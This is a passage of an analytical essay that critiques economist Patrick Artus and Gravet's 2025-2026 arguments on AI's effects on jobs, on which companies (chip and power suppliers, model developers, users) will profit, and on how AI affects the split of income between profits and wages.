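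Artus and Gravet make this worse by treating the change in each sector's employment as evidence of what AI does there. Goods production includes construction in American statistics, so some of the new jobs may come from building data centres rather than from AI enriching workers' tasks. Professional services are an even more doubtful example. INSEE reports that American employment in professional, scientific and technical services fell by 0.2% in 2025, and by 1.6% in computer systems design. Artus and Gravet may use a broader category, but AI is unlikely to have turned from a substitute into a complement within a few months.

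To isolate AI's effect, economists have to estimate what employment would have been without it. Chopard and colleagues describe the usual method. Researchers score occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do or speed up, then compare employment in the most and least exposed occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. If employment had been growing by 3% a year in both groups, then slowed to 1% in the most exposed group but stayed at 3% in the least exposed, the estimated effect would be the gap of two percentage points.

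Results from this method also vary. Chopard and colleagues cite an analysis that used five measures of exposure to AI. Only two showed a statistically significant relative rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points.

On total employment, research up to mid-2026 mostly agrees with Artus. Chopard and colleagues list five recent studies. Three found no effect, another found either no effect or a slightly positive one, and the fifth, on the United Kingdom, found a negative effect. They suggest two reasons why most of the studies found no job losses. Only about 20% of firms in the European Union used AI in 2025, and firms that adopt it often grow and hire more people, although their competitors may cut jobs. In the United States, employers attributed between 4.5% and 6.2% of the redundancies announced in 2025 to AI, and some of them probably used it as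 an excuse. But most of the studies cover AI systems that are less capable than newer ones, so they are a weak guide to how AI will affect employment in future.

Sector totals can also hide large changes in who gets hired. INSEE found that employment in French IT and information services fell by 3.0% between late 2023 and late 2025, even as output kept growing. People aged 15 to 29, excluding those on work-study contracts, accounted for more than the entire fall, while employment among those aged 30 to 54 rose. INSEE cautions that AI may not be the only cause, since hiring was slowing across France, but it describes the change as sudden.

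Artus and Gravet do not break their figures down by age or skill, although Artus and Lefeuvre looked at both in 2000. The omission matters because Artus's plans for France depend on getting more people into work, including the young, and a sector could keep its total employment steady for years while offering fewer first jobs.

Other economists are more worried. "We Must Act Now", a statement published in July 2026 by more than 200 economists and researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, warns that AI could transform the economy faster and on a larger scale than the Industrial Revolution did, and that large-scale job losses are among the risks. Developpez.com, a French technology site, covered it under the headline *Les économistes commencent à se rallier à l'idée que l'IA détruit* ("Economists Are Coming Round to the Idea That AI Destroys [Jobs]"). The headline goes further than the statement,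 which is about what AI could do. The warning doesn't contradict Artus's reading of the summer's job figures, but if it is right, we can't be very confident that the same pattern will continue.

The AI company Anthropic has described a more extreme possibility. The day after Artus and Gravet's note appeared, Euronews' *Anthropic* (2026) reported the company's view that AI could bring 15% growth and mass unemployment by 2030. *Selon Anthropic, l'IA pourrait faire bondir le PIB US de 32 %*, another Developpez.com article, describes the company's three scenarios. In the mildest, AI has about as much effect as the internet did. In the most radical, it raises American GDP by 32%, and office workers risk lower pay and high unemployment while manual trades gain. Anthropic sells AI, so it benefits if people believe the technology is powerful.

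Artus's view is closest to the mildest scenario. It depends on people keeping enough valuable work in the sectors where he now considers AI a complement. If AI could also do the enriched tasks, professional services could start losing jobs as information and finance did, and the gains he expects there would no longer offset losses elsewhere.

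## Who does he expect to profit from AI?

Artus expects the companies that sell chips and electricity to AI developers to be the safest investment in AI. He is wary of companies that build large general models, because they have to invest so much, and of companies that use AI, because developers may charge them high prices. He gave this ranking in December 2025 as advice on which shares to buy. In September 2026 he asked more broadly how AI divides income between companies and employees, and was less sure how much power developers would have over prices.

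### The December 2025 share advice

Artus and Gravet sort companies into three groups. The users of AI include industrial firms, financial services, healthcare and makers of everyday consumer goods. The suppliers sell developers what they need to build and run models, and the main examples are the chip designer Nvidia and power companies. The developers are Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Apple, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed on a stock exchange.

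Their argument starts with the cost of AI. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the world invested $1,479 billion in AI in 2025, and they put spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at nearly $400 billion. Gartner's total is very broad and includes $455 billion of services and software. In September 2026 Artus and Gravet used a Goldman Sachs figure of about $1,000 billion for 2026, which would mean a sharp fall if the two firms were measuring the same thing. The $400 billion is more useful here because the developers themselves have to earn a return on it.

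Artus and Gravet strongly doubt that profits will grow enough to maintain the developers' return on capital. They also expect only a few companies to share the market for AI models. Those companies could charge high prices and keep the gains from AI at the expense of users.

They therefore prefer suppliers of chips, electricity and water, for which they expect AI to create huge demand. They also like makers of specialised models, which perform one task and need less investment. But they do not name any such company, so an investor cannot do much with this part of the advice. They also expect these developers to have less power over prices, so the recommendation works only if the lower investment makes up for the lower profit on each sale.

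The advice on suppliers also has a weakness, because developers that earn disappointing returns will eventually buy fewer chips. Crédit Agricole (2026) describes a financing loop that connects chip makers such as Nvidia, cloud companies such as Microsoft, and model developers such as OpenAI. The bank's economists warn that this loop keeps technology shares rising but could lead to a severe correction if the promised profits do not appear. Nvidia would struggle to replace its largest customers, so it is more exposed than a power company, which can sell its electricity to someone else.

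Artus and Gravet also do not compare Nvidia's share price with its earnings, though they chart the past price. If investors already expect Nvidia to grow quickly, the current price will reflect that, and the company could do as well as Artus predicts without its shareholders earning much.

### How a developer can have market power and falling returns

Developers can keep most of the gains from AI and still earn a lower return on capital. Suppose a developer has invested 500 and earns a profit of 100. It then invests another 400 in data centres, and its profit rises to 140. Suppose also that a company in a competitive market would earn 8% on its capital. Any profit above that is oligopoly rent, which the developer earns because it has few rivals.

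| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 500 | 900 |
| Profit | 100 | 140 |
| Return on capital | 20% | 15.6% |
| Profit at the competitive rate of 8% | 40 | 72 |
| Oligopoly rent | 60 | 68 |

The developer's rent rises even though its return on capital falls. Its shareholders are better off because the additional 400 earns 40, or 10%, more than the 8% they could get elsewhere. If the new data centres had earned only 5%, profit would have risen to 120 but the rent would have fallen to 48. A falling average return therefore does not by itself make a share unattractive. Artus and Gravet would have to show that the new investment earns less than shareholders could get elsewhere, and they do not estimate its return.

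Their best evidence is OpenAI's finances. In *Y a-t-il un risque de crise financière ?*, published two weeks before the share advice, Artus and Gravet (2025) put the company's 2025 revenue at about $13 billion and its losses over the first three quarters at $19 billion. OpenAI had announced $1.4 trillion of investment over nine years and did not expect a profit until 2030. To earn 8% on that investment, it would need an annual profit of $112 billion, more than eight times its 2025 revenue.

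The large listed companies have also continued to increase their spending. Early in 2026, Artus wrote in *Could a financial crisis occur in the United States* that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to invest a total of $600 billion in AI that year. About half of the money came from the private debt market, where lenders were loosening their conditions. Disappointing profits could therefore hurt lenders as well as shareholders.

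This is an awkward position for Artus, who spent years criticising shareholders for insisting on returns of 12%. If 12% were the minimum acceptable return, the developer in the example should not have built its new data centres. However, investment can be good for the economy and poor for the people who finance it, and in December 2025 he was writing for investors.

### Will a few companies control the market?

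Artus has twice changed his view on who will profit from AI. On 25 November 2025 he and Gravet wrote that nobody knew how the market for AI models would be organised. Developers would be very profitable in an oligopoly, but if they had to compete, more of the gains would stay with users. On 9 December they said the market would be oligopolistic. By September 2026 they were again treating the question as open, writing that the price of tokens would include an oligopoly rent if few companies controlled the market, but would be close to marginal cost (the cost of producing one more token) if the market were competitive.

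The only reason they gave in December was that few companies would share the market. That does not guarantee high prices. If customers can easily switch and developers have spare computing capacity, even two developers may keep undercutting each other's prices.

But prices at marginal cost would not cover the cost of developing the models. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and then $1 on computing for every million tokens it sells. It never recovers the $1 billion if it charges $1 per million tokens, but at $3 it does so after selling 500 trillion tokens. Developers that cannot charge more than marginal cost will eventually have to stop training new models or leave the market, and the survivors will then face less competition. This is a good reason to expect some oligopoly rent in the long run, but we cannot infer from it how large the rent will be.

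Many users have gained little from AI so far. Delacroix (2026), in *Intelligence artificielle*, reports an analysis by the investment firm Apollo Global Management in which 49% of executives had found that their AI investments cost more than they brought in. This supports Artus's caution about users, but it does not show that developers are taking the gains. AI may not yet have produced much gain in those companies, and OpenAI was also losing money in 2025. The suppliers were paid either way, which fits Artus's preference for them.

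His uncertainty in September 2026 most affects his advice on companies that use AI. He had told investors to be careful with these companies' shares because he expected developers to take the gains. If developers have to compete on price, that reason no longer holds, and users might become the better investment. Suppliers could do well either way, as long as developers keep buying from them.

### Are profits rising at employees' expense because of AI?

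In the last of their four questions in September 2026, Artus and Gravet ask how AI affects the division of income. They list four possible beneficiaries: companies that produce models, their suppliers, companies that use models, and employees. The suppliers now include cloud companies as well as makers of chips and memory. Microsoft and Amazon, which the share advice treated as developers, sell cloud computing, so they are suppliers too. An investor who followed the advice would have reasons both to favour them and to be careful.

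Artus and Gravet observe that in the United States, where AI has developed very quickly, profits have grown strongly while employees' purchasing power has stagnated. Their first measure of profit is the profit of non-financial companies after tax and interest, as a percentage of GDP. Their second is the price of value added divided by unit labour cost, which is what companies pay their staff for each unit of output. This second measure is the inverse of the wage share, so it rises from 1.67 to 1.79 when the wage share falls from 60% to 56%.

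These figures cover the whole economy, so they cannot show how much of the change comes from AI. Artus has described the same pattern over a much longer period. In *Neuf caractéristiques de la période présente qui la rendent particulière* (Artus, April 2026), he attributed the rise in American inequality to a shift in the division of income and to weak competition rules. He illustrated the shift with hourly productivity and real pay from 1995 onwards. In his books on wage austerity, he also blames causes unrelated to AI.

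The economic effects of AI also look too small to explain a large national change. In *Les deux moteurs du boom de l'IA*, Furman (2026), who was President Obama's chief economic adviser, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of the boom. He found that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Higher share prices brought the total to about 0.6%. He saw some signs that AI was making companies more productive, but considered them small and debatable.

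AI could still have raised profits at the companies that sell the equipment. When a cloud company buys chips, the seller records its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. Total profits can therefore rise during an investment boom before anyone has made money from using AI. Artus and Gravet's first measure strengthens this effect because it uses gross profits, which normally means profits before depreciation. If a company spends $1 billion on chips and replaces them after five years, its gross profit leaves out a cost of $200 million a year.

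Tariffs could also explain why purchasing power has stagnated. In January 2026 Artus and Gravet reported that American tariffs rose from 2.2% to 16.8% of the value of imports during 2025. They cited estimates of the effect on inflation ranging from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points. Unless pay rises to match, employees can buy less. Tariffs explain the growth in profits less well, because companies that absorb part of the cost earn less on each sale.

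Artus has a theory of how AI could hold down pay. According to a summary of his 16 January 2026 column on Allnews, he expects people who lose their jobs to find low-skilled work in less sophisticated industries, while productivity rises in the industries that use AI. If this is already happening on a large scale, the wage share should be falling fastest in the industries that have adopted AI most. Comparing industries would therefore be a much better test than looking at national totals.

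The stock market boom has also made wealthy households richer, even if AI has not yet changed pay very much. According to Artus and Gravet's January figures, the richest 1% of Americans own half of all shares. Among people earning over $100,000 a year, 87% own some shares, compared with 28% of those earning under $50,000.

### How could the share advice be tested?

Artus prefers shares in suppliers such as Nvidia to shares in developers, so Nvidia's share price alone is not enough to judge his advice. If Nvidia fell by 10% while the developers fell by 20%, his preference would be right, even though an investor who followed it would lose money.

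The starting date matters too. Suppose a share rises from 100 to 133 after the advice and then loses a quarter of its value. An investor who bought it on the day of the advice has roughly broken even, while one who bought at the peak has lost a quarter of their money.

A proper test would compare the returns of all three groups, including dividends, from 9 December 2025. It would have to assume how much to put into each company and how long to hold the shares, because Artus and Gravet did not say. An index of chip companies would be only a rough guide, because it includes many companies besides Nvidia and leaves out the power companies Artus also recommended.

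One year of share prices can show whether an investor would have made money, but it is a poor test of the reasoning. Suppose suppliers beat the other groups by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is plausible for a few volatile shares. They would still do worse in about 40% of years. Interest rates and elections also move share prices, and neither has much to do with whether AI developers can charge high prices.

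Artus was wary of the market as a whole even while he recommended chip makers. In November 2025 he and Gravet listed the very high valuation of American technology companies among four possible causes of a financial crisis, but they did not mention it in their share advice two weeks later. In January 2026 they pointed out that American share prices were 40.8 times companies' average earnings over the previous ten years, adjusted for inflation. That ratio had peaked at 42.9 in August 2000, before the internet crash. In April Artus called the situation fairly similar to the one just before that crash. A crash like that would probably bring down Nvidia's share price too, even if its sales kept growing.
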